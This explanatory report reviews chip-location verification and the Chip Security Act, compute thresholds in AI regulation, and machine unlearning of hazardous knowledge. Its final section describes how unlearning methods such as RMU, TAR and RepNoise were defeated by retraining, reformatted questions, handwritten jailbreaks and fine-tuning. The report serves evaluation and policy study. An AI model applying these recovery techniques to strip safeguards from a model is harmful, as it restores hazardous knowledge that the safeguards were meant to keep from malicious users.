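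Foster also wanted to prevent chips from starting without a valid licence, which Reuters described as technically harder than checking their location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced that month, focused on location. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the security mechanisms the act might involve, including periodic contact with a server. Eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill on 15 May, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

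Some of the bill's supporters went further than its sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote that the method needed only a software update, that working prototypes ran on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that with verification in place "China loses its smuggling pipeline". Another page from the same campaign, by the Center for AI Safety, called location verification "proven technology" that could be deployed at scale. A prototype on an H100 shows that a chip can answer a timed message, but not how the system performs when the chip's owner tries to deceive it.

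Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, who sponsored the House bill, made a more modest claim in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 20 March 2026. They wrote that no tool is "foolproof", but that new methods would let companies export with more confidence (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026).

### Objections and denials

By the time Foster announced his plans, Nvidia had publicly claimed that it could not track its products after selling them, according to Reuters. Its best-known response to the idea of built-in controls, the August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued instead that a way to disable chips remotely would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. The post compared such controls to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access. The U.S. government introduced the device in 1993, and researchers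 soon found serious flaws in it.

Nvidia argued in its post that built-in controls were unwise. It didn't claim that location checks were impossible, and it accepted optional software that customers control, including diagnostics and performance monitoring. This matters for the Chip Security Act, which doesn't require a kill switch. A location check that customers knowingly installed could be consistent with the post, although a law requiring it would mean they couldn't refuse.

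Other opponents did question feasibility. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* called real-time tracking "simply not feasible at scale", partly because chips sit inside devices and servers whose ownership and use can be hard to trace. It argued that knowing a chip is in a server in Singapore, for example, means little without context. This is a good reason not to treat a chip's location as proof of who is using it, but it doesn't show that the location can't be measured.

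Technology trade associations argued in a letter that the method was untested and needed years of further review, including validation "at a global deployment scale". The Action Fund replied that this validation requirement was circular, since nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it. That criticism is fair given the wording, but a regulator could start with a few thousand chips and find out how often the check fails before requiring it everywhere.

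In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill's tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". By then, one of its members had announced software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

Foster later said that Nvidia was also more confident in private. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, he recalled that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), a summary of that report, adds that Foster acknowledged Nvidia put nothing in writing, and that the company did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Foster cosponsors the bill, so his recollection alone is weak evidence.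 However, according to the Action Fund, Nvidia itself had described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop".

### Nvidia builds the software

Nvidia's product is better evidence of what the company can do. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country its chips were in. The software measures the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers. A company official expected it to locate chips about as well as other internet-based services do, which suggests an accuracy closer to Fist's estimate than to the Action Fund's 50 miles.

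Customers could choose whether to install the feature, so it could help an honest company keep track of its equipment, but a smuggler could decline to install it. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its newest chips, the Blackwell generation, which have better security features for attestation than the earlier Hopper and Ampere chips. Nvidia was still examining options for the older chips.

When Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, it confirmed that the product could indicate which country a chip was in but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked again in October 2026, Nvidia replied that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion", which it called "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power.

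Nvidia's position changed within weeks. On 30 November, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool will verify the identity and location of chips for audits by BIS. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

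The requirement removes the choice for one group of customers but doesn't cover other overseas buyers. Nvidia also runs the servers that measure the delay, according to its 2025 description of the software. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A company that earns money from every sale has less reason than an outsider to look for signs that a large customer is smuggling chips.

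Calls in Washington for location checks led China's top cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips. Nvidia denies that its chips have any. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could build a location check without weakening its chips' security.

### From "no evidence" to a Senate hearing

Huang's public statements about smuggling also changed. In May 2025, he said "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). He pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes, so nobody could carry it off in a backpack. On 3 December 2026, he told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls.

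The first statement was doubtful even when he made it. Singapore had already charged three people with fraud in a case involving servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. That June, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wrote that six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, totalling tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. A server's weight also matters little to smugglers who use freight companies and false paperwork.

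The Action Fund cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. That is more than four times the 32,000 chips that could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five weeks in the earlier example. Smugglers probably supplied many buyers, so no single laboratory would have had all the chips, but the total does not seem insignificant.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

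By 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act but was close to doing so. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach them (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

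If the bill passes, the Commerce Department could satisfy it without using pings. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee approved in March lists pings as one of about four options. Others include inspections of the buyer's site and, as the Action Fund explains, certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. The bill also allows, but does not require, the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, and pings are of little use without that record.

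Some of the alternatives are easier to fool. In March 2026, U.S. prosecutors announced charges against employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer for smuggling billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. Cotton and Huizenga's letter describes how the smugglers built dummy servers, used hair dryers to remove the labels from the real ones, and stuck those labels on the dummies to deceive auditors. A signed ping would have exposed the dummies, since a label can't sign a message. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which could be announced in advance and so give smugglers time to prepare.

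The timetable is also slow. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first requirements might not take effect until December 2027. The Commerce Department would then have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and two more years to require them if it chose to.

### What a check could do about smuggling

CSET concluded that the government could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that it would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It compared methods on four criteria: whether others can verify the result, accuracy, security, and how easily inspectors can repeat the check. It found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. Pings were more robust than video inspections, inspections by mail and inventory software. They were also more cost-effective than physical inspections and would scale better.

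Even an imprecise check could be useful, as an invented example shows. Suppose that buyers abroad have registered chips at 1,000 sites, and that smugglers have moved the chips from 50 of those sites to China. Those 50 sites fail the check because their chips answer too slowly or don't answer at all. Poor connections and maintenance also cause 28 or 29 of the other 950 sites (about 3%) to fail. Inspectors who choose sites at random would find smuggling at one in 20. If they visit only the sites that failed the check, they would find it at almost two in three. This is the benefit Fist had in mind when he told Reuters that BIS has "no idea" which chips to investigate first.

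However, the inspectors would arrive after the chips had left. The Chip Security Act explicitly does not require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch, so a chip that fails its check in Shenzhen can go on training models there. The smugglers would lose the shell company that bought it and perhaps some of their people, and they would need a new buyer for the next shipment. If investigators traced one shipment quickly, they could also stop later ones. Not requiring a kill switch or similar mechanism answers Nvidia's main objection, but it limits the check to detecting and deterring smuggling.

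Smugglers could also register chips near the Chinese border, where it is hard to tell from a landmark which side a chip is on, or buy older chips without the software. Expensive tricks such as extracting keys become worthwhile when a single shipment is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese companies can also rent chips in Malaysia, which a location check wouldn't detect because the chips stay there.

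CSET says that location verification has significant shortcomings, which limit its "ultimate net value" and have received too little attention. The Action Fund's defence of the bill supports that last point, because it answers seven objections, on matters such as backdoors, privacy and exports, but does not discuss how smugglers might evade the check. The SIA's phrase "potentially infeasible" is also unhelpful, because it doesn't identify which part of the system might fail.

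In some cases, American investigators already use another method, hiding tracking devices in server shipments they consider likely to be diverted, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which summarises a Reuters report. A tracker can follow a shipment on its way to China, when investigators may still be able to intervene. But they have to choose which shipments to track, while a ping could in principle cover every connected chip for years.

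### How the claims scored

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| IAPS, 2024: software checks are feasible in the near future | Borne out |
| IAPS, 2024: a system would cost less than $1 million for several years | Undecided |
| Nvidia, by May 2025: it cannot track chips after selling them | Overturned |
| Foster and Moolenaar, May 2025: the technology already exists | Borne out |
| Tech Policy Press: real-time tracking is not feasible at scale | Undecided |
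| Center for AI Safety Action Fund: pings locate a chip to within about 50 miles | Undecided |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund: with verification, China loses its smuggling pipeline | Undecided |
| SIA, March 2026: the tracking mandates are untested | Borne out in a weaker form |

We read Foster and Moolenaar as claiming that engineers could build a location check with the technology of the time. Nvidia did so within about seven months, using software on chips it already sold. If they meant that a system that could withstand professional smugglers was ready for use, our verdict would be undecided, because the evidence so far comes from prototypes and cooperative customers.

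Nvidia's claim can also be read in two ways. If the company meant that it had no tracking system in early 2025, it may have been right. But most listeners would have taken "cannot" to mean that tracking was impossible, which Fleet Intelligence contradicts. The table leaves out the August 2025 post because it didn't address whether location checks could work.

The SIA's word "untested" was too strong because prototypes existed, but it was fair to say that nobody had tested them at large scale against smugglers. No outcome could prove "potentially infeasible" wrong, so that claim can't be judged. IAPS's cost estimate can't be checked yet because nobody has spent several years running the kind of system it described. CSET's word "non-trivial" suggests that IAPS's $1 million was too low, but CSET was describing a national programme with inspectors, which is a larger undertaking than the software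 scheme IAPS priced.

The Action Fund's claim about China's smuggling pipeline depends on a law that Congress has not passed, so it can't yet be tested. It is also a much stronger claim than CSET's. If mandatory checks halved the number of smuggled chips, CSET's prediction would be right but the Action Fund's would be wrong, because tens of thousands of chips a year could still get through. Huang, whose company now requires some of these checks, told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

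## Using training compute to decide which models to regulate

Checking a chip's location doesn't show what anyone trains on it. Several governments have tried to regulate training more directly, with rules that apply once a developer has used more than a set number of operations to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has to assess and reduce the risks. A threshold like this can fail if regulators can't tell which models are above it, or if the models above it aren't the dangerous ones.

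### Estimating a model's training compute

For each token a model reads, it performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. In training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter for each token. Training therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, and producing text takes about 2 × parameters × tokens. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses these approximations.

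Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25, almost four times the threshold. The factor of six is approximate, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a typical range of 5 to 8. Any factor in that range puts the smaller Llama model below the threshold and the larger one above it. But for a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the range gives 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, so its developer would need a more careful count.

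A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models made by further training existing ones, does this for each stage of training with the EU's formula. In one stage, 16 chips, each with a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, ran for about three hours at 30% of that speed, which comes to 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. The larger model's stages total 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developers had assumed 30% throughout instead of using measured values, their total would have been less than half as large.

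Outsiders know much less about a model's training compute than its developer does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates the compute of some undisclosed training runs from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at 2.0 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold, when its actual compute was below it. Regulators therefore depend on what developers report.

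### The claims of 2023 and 2024

The most optimistic claims were that compute is easy to observe. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, called it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from someone much more easily than it can data or algorithms. They also wrote that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". However, they warned that better algorithms could weaken controls based on compute, and that specialised models might be dangerous with very little compute.

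Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued more narrowly that training compute was the most suitable metric available at the time for an initial filter to identify models that deserved a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gave the main reason to expect this to work, which was that the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

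Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that thresholds as implemented were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker pointed out that no government had justified its choice of threshold, and that small models were improving quickly. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also objected that the rules didn't explain how to count operations when a developer builds on someone else's model, or when only part of a model is active at a time. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI company that published *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on the essay. Cohere had a commercial interest in the rules, as did OpenAI, where several of Sastry's co-authors worked.

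A third claim, about verification, came from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of training and check that they lead from one snapshot to the next. Governments would also track the chip supply, so that nobody could assemble a large unmonitored stock.

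Sampling reduces the number of chips that inspectors would need to check under such a scheme. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and a secret training run uses a tenth of them. If inspectors examine 50 chips at random, the chance that they miss every chip in the secret run is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This works only if the chips' records are trustworthy and the inspectors know about all 100,000 chips. Shavit presented the plan as a set of open technical problems, not as something governments could deploy immediately.

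### From a US order to state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later, xAI released Grok-3, the first model to pass 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, so there was little opportunity to test the order's general threshold.

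The biological threshold already looked doubtful. Hooker noted that a model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six without appearing notably more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

A second federal rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, also used 10^26 to decide which models' weights needed export controls. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

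The EU's threshold has lasted longer, and the European Commission has answered many of the objections about how to count training compute. Its 2025 guidelines explain what to include, and its *General FAQ* adds a lower indicator of 10^23 FLOP for deciding whether a model that generates language, images from text or video from text is general-purpose. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that they will meet it. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers can learn this during planning, because they allocate compute for large runs in advance. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a developer that believes its model is less capable than its training compute suggests has to prove it.

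The guidelines also set out when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. The indicative test, described in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model and its compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25. Thomson's developers used about a seventh of that amount. Fine-tuning typically uses under 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove its safeguards would therefore almost never meet the test.

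American states returned to the 10^26 threshold but added a test of company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute total and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure from January 2027, when a similar Illinois law also takes effect. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, and the test spares universities and start-ups, but also any small company that trains a very capable model.

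### Capability that the total doesn't measure

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many practice answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divides the computation for a common version of the method into three steps: writing the answers, checking them against a reference copy of the model, and updating the weights. Under the earlier approximations, these steps take 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 operations per parameter for each token written. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model would have to write about 5.3 trillion tokens of practice answers to cross the EU's threshold. The EU and California both count this kind of training toward their thresholds, so it can push a model over one, but it can also make a model much more capable well before then.

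Inference, or running a finished model, adds ability that training compute doesn't measure. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best. Hooker cites a 2023 estimate that a group of such techniques gives gains of 5 to 20 times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a system that kept improving as its inference compute grew 10,000-fold, but warns that an older model such as GPT-4 might not use that much compute well. A threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer used the model, which its developer can't know in advance.

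Distillation lets a small model learn from the output of a larger one. Suppose a 405-billion-parameter teacher generates a trillion tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter student trains on those and 14 trillion others. Generating the tokens takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the student takes 7.2 × 10^23. Even if regulators count both, the total is less than a sixth of the EU's threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that staying below the threshold may not avoid the AI Act, because the Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on benchmarks and other indicators.

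There is no agreed way to divide a current model's ability between these sources. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their benchmark scores, because these models' use of inference compute changes how scores relate to training compute.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) lists two near-frontier models below the EU's threshold: DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Inflection-2, a much weaker model from 2023, reached 10^25 FLOP. R1's total is low partly because its base model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. A regulator that multiplied by all 671 billion would count operations that never took place and put the model well above the threshold.

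This doesn't refute Transformer's argument, since the leading models still used more compute than R1. A compute threshold is a reasonable way for regulators to identify the most capable models of the day. It may work less well for identifying models with a specific dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, because each year's models may reach that ability with less compute than the previous year's.

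### How many models cross the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI considered the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and a median of 81 models above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. The start of 2027 is only weeks away, but Epoch AI's 2025 list is too old to show which scenario was closest. Epoch AI's forecast also counts all variants of a base model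 as one model, so a regulator who counts each release would find more.

If the forecasts are roughly right, regulators will want to raise the thresholds to keep the number of models manageable. Hooker proposed adjusting them automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models. But more efficient training is a reason to lower the thresholds. Scher and colleagues, who want to halt progress towards superintelligence, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed international agreements and finds that only four specify thresholds. Those four would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

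### Rules on renting compute

In 2009, the US export-control agency, BIS, concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that export controls therefore didn't stop data centres from renting chips to Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully import them.

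That changed on 19 November 2026 with a new rule that BIS (2026) said would prevent companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For 16-bit numbers, the threshold equals 750 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations per second.

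The rule limits computing capacity rather than the total computation used for one model, so it applies to inference as well as training. It still allows substantial training runs. A Chinese company that rented capacity just below the threshold and used it at 40% of top speed would need about five months to do as many operations as DeepSeek-R1 required.

A company might also split a training run between several data centres. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that this would undermine checks based on how much compute each customer rents. The new rule partly addresses the objection by counting data centres together if they are networked to share work. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, so nobody yet knows how well the rule works.

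### Verifying a training run

Shavit proposed that outside inspectors use chip records to verify training runs, but there appears to be no public case of this being done for a commercial run. The Thomson figures show that a developer can calculate training compute, but they come from the developer itself. Epoch AI's estimates are independent, but too rough to tell whether a model near a threshold is above or below it.

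Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. However, their plan would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to those chips, and would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. They propose developing tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips later, to reduce the number of inspections. Three years after Shavit's paper, letting inspectors rely on the chips' own records was still a research goal.

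### Where experts divided

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts in September and October 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. They disagreed most about the statement that some thresholds should be based on training compute, which had a mean rating of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.97.

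Survey respondents largely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable (mean 1.20). They agreed less strongly with using it to identify models for further scrutiny (0.68). Company respondents leaned slightly against this use, with a mean of −0.17, while the others averaged 0.79. This may be because companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, or because they know more about how developers could avoid a threshold, but the survey can't separate these explanations. It also closed three months before DeepSeek released R1, so opinions may have shifted since.

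### How the claims scored

| Claim | The threshold can be applied | It picks out the dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023: inspectors could verify large training runs from chip records | Undecided | – |
| Sastry and colleagues, 2024: compute is easy to measure, report and verify | Borne out in a weaker form | – |
| Heim and Koessler, 2024: training compute is the most suitable first filter | Borne out | Undecided |
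| Hooker, 2024: fixed thresholds won't keep up with the changing link between compute and performance | – | Borne out |
| Hooker, 2024: thresholds are likely to fail to reduce risk | – | Undecided |
| Hyperdimensional: decentralised training will undermine thresholds | Undecided | – |

Developers can measure and report their compute, but verification, one of the three things Sastry and colleagues promised, still depends on trusting the developer. Hooker complained that the rules didn't define how to count operations. The table omits this complaint because regulators could fix the problem, and the EU has since fixed much of it.

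Hooker's two claims get different verdicts because a threshold can be a poor measure of capability and still reduce risk, if the developers it covers take precautions they would otherwise have skipped. Heim and Koessler compare compute with other metrics. To test their claim, someone would have to evaluate a year's major models for dangerous abilities, then check which of compute, revenue or benchmark scores would have identified the most dangerous models with the fewest false alarms. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

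## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

A developer could make a model less dangerous by removing its knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons, so that malicious users couldn't extract it. Researchers call this unlearning. Several methods from 2023 and 2024 seemed to work, but other researchers tested them and found that the knowledge had not been fully removed.

### Three aims with one name

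The term comes from work on privacy. EU data protection law lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, and researchers wondered how a company could also remove that data's influence on a model it had already trained. The surest way is to delete the records and train a new model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that the deleted records can't have influenced the new model, but retraining is often too expensive for today's largest models.

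Safety researchers usually want to remove a whole body of knowledge, regardless of where the model learned it. Deleting a list of records may not achieve this, because a model can derive dangerous knowledge from harmless facts. Bogen and colleagues point out that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Researchers therefore collect examples of text the model should forget and text it should retain. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) write in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that these examples don't have to come from the model's own training data.

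A third aim is only to stop the model from producing certain outputs. A developer can do this by training the model further or by adding software that filters its answers. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of 13 unlearning methods, notes that methods that leave the weights unchanged may suppress an answer without removing the knowledge behind it.

Stopping a model from outputting dangerous knowledge may be enough if a company hosts the model and users can only send it prompts, but not if an attacker has the weights, whether they were released openly or stolen.

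### How RMU scrambles hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost over $200,000 to develop. The questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge or is closely related to it, so researchers can measure a model's hazardous knowledge without publishing any. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a version with about 3,700 questions.

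The same paper introduced an unlearning method called CUT, an early form of RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Each layer of a model passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces useless activations at one chosen layer, while ordinary text produces almost the same activations as before.

1. The developer collects hazardous text, such as research papers on the topics to forget, and ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles.
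2. The developer keeps an unaltered copy of the model and picks a target for the activations on hazardous text. CUT found its target by comparing the activations for "You are a novice at" a topic with those for "You are an expert at" it. RMU uses a random direction.
3. On hazardous text, the "forget loss" is the squared distance between the model's activations and the target. On ordinary text, the "retain loss" is the squared distance between the model's activations and those of the unaltered copy.
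4. Training adjusts a few layers to reduce the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. A larger α protects ordinary knowledge more strongly.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. A sentence about a virus produces (2, 1) and the target is (10, −6), so the forget loss starts at 8² + 7² = 113. A sentence about Tudor kings still matches the unaltered copy, so its retain loss is 0. A change to the weights then moves the virus sentence to (6, −2) and shifts one of the Tudor sentence's activations by 1. The forget loss falls to 32 and the retain loss rises to 1. If α is 10, the total loss falls from 113 to 42, but if α is 100, it rises to 132, and training would have to find a change that alters the Tudor sentence less.

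On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, the method lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%. Random guessing would score about 25% on either set. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The MMLU score of a 34-billion-parameter model fell further, from 72.9% to 69.0%. Most of the loss was in related subjects, with sharp drops on MMLU's virology and computer security questions. People who defend against attacks also need that knowledge.

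### Gone or only hidden

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had already tried to make a model forget a fictional world. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), they estimated what the model would write if it had never read about Harry Potter, and trained it to write that instead. Their subtitle called this "approximate unlearning". Another team, Lynch and colleagues, later recovered the information in several ways, one of which was simply to change the format of the questions, as Deeb and Roger (2024) recount in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

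Li and colleagues went further, writing that their method, RMU, did not "merely mask or hide the information superficially", and that an unlearned model would lack hazardous knowledge even after a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. They supported this with two tests. In one, a simple classifier trained to read the right answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. In the other, the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps of an automated jailbreak that had worked on the original model in under 50. However, the jailbreak test used just one question from each of two subjects, and people later jailbroke RMU models with prompts they wrote by hand.

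The classifier test has a different weakness. RMU works by scrambling activations, so a classifier's failure to find the answers there doesn't show that they are gone from the weights. To test for this, Deeb and Roger used facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made the model unlearn all of these facts, then retrained it on 628 of them and asked it about 157 others. If the model had lost those 157 facts, retraining on the 628 could not bring them back.

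Retraining recovered most of the removed knowledge. With RMU and two other methods, the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This figure slightly overstates the recovery, because some correct answers come from guessing. If the original model answered 60% of four-choice questions correctly, for example, an unlearned model at 88% of that would answer about 53% correctly, which is roughly four-fifths of the original's lead over the 25% expected from guessing. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was supposed to retain dropped to 25%, retraining recovered much of what it was supposed to forget.

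Two of the three methods worked much better on invented birthdays that the researchers had recently taught the model through fine-tuning. On these, the retrained model reached less than 35% of the original model's accuracy. Some evaluations of unlearning use facts added this way, so they can make a method look more reliable than it would be on knowledge from the original training.

Lee and colleagues showed why a model's answers can't establish whether knowledge has been removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly identical. When they then trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster. One explanation for such results, proposed in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), is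 that unlearning tends to build something that suppresses the knowledge instead of erasing it.

Bogen and colleagues cite a study in which training an unlearned model on unrelated, harmless material restored its answers about biohazards. A company that fine-tuned such a model for its own business could therefore undo the unlearning by accident. Two years after RMU appeared, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still described methods for removing hazardous knowledge as potentially "shallow or recoverable".

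### Safeguards meant to withstand retraining

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make retraining harder with a method called TAR, which they proposed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It trains a model against simulated attacks to slow real ones. According to Deeb and Roger, that paper showed that TAR was vulnerable to a kind of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in later tests TAR was also weak against other fine-tuning, and that it made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

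RepNoise, another method from 2024, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They had to try many training settings first, so a developer who tried only a few might have concluded that the safeguard worked.

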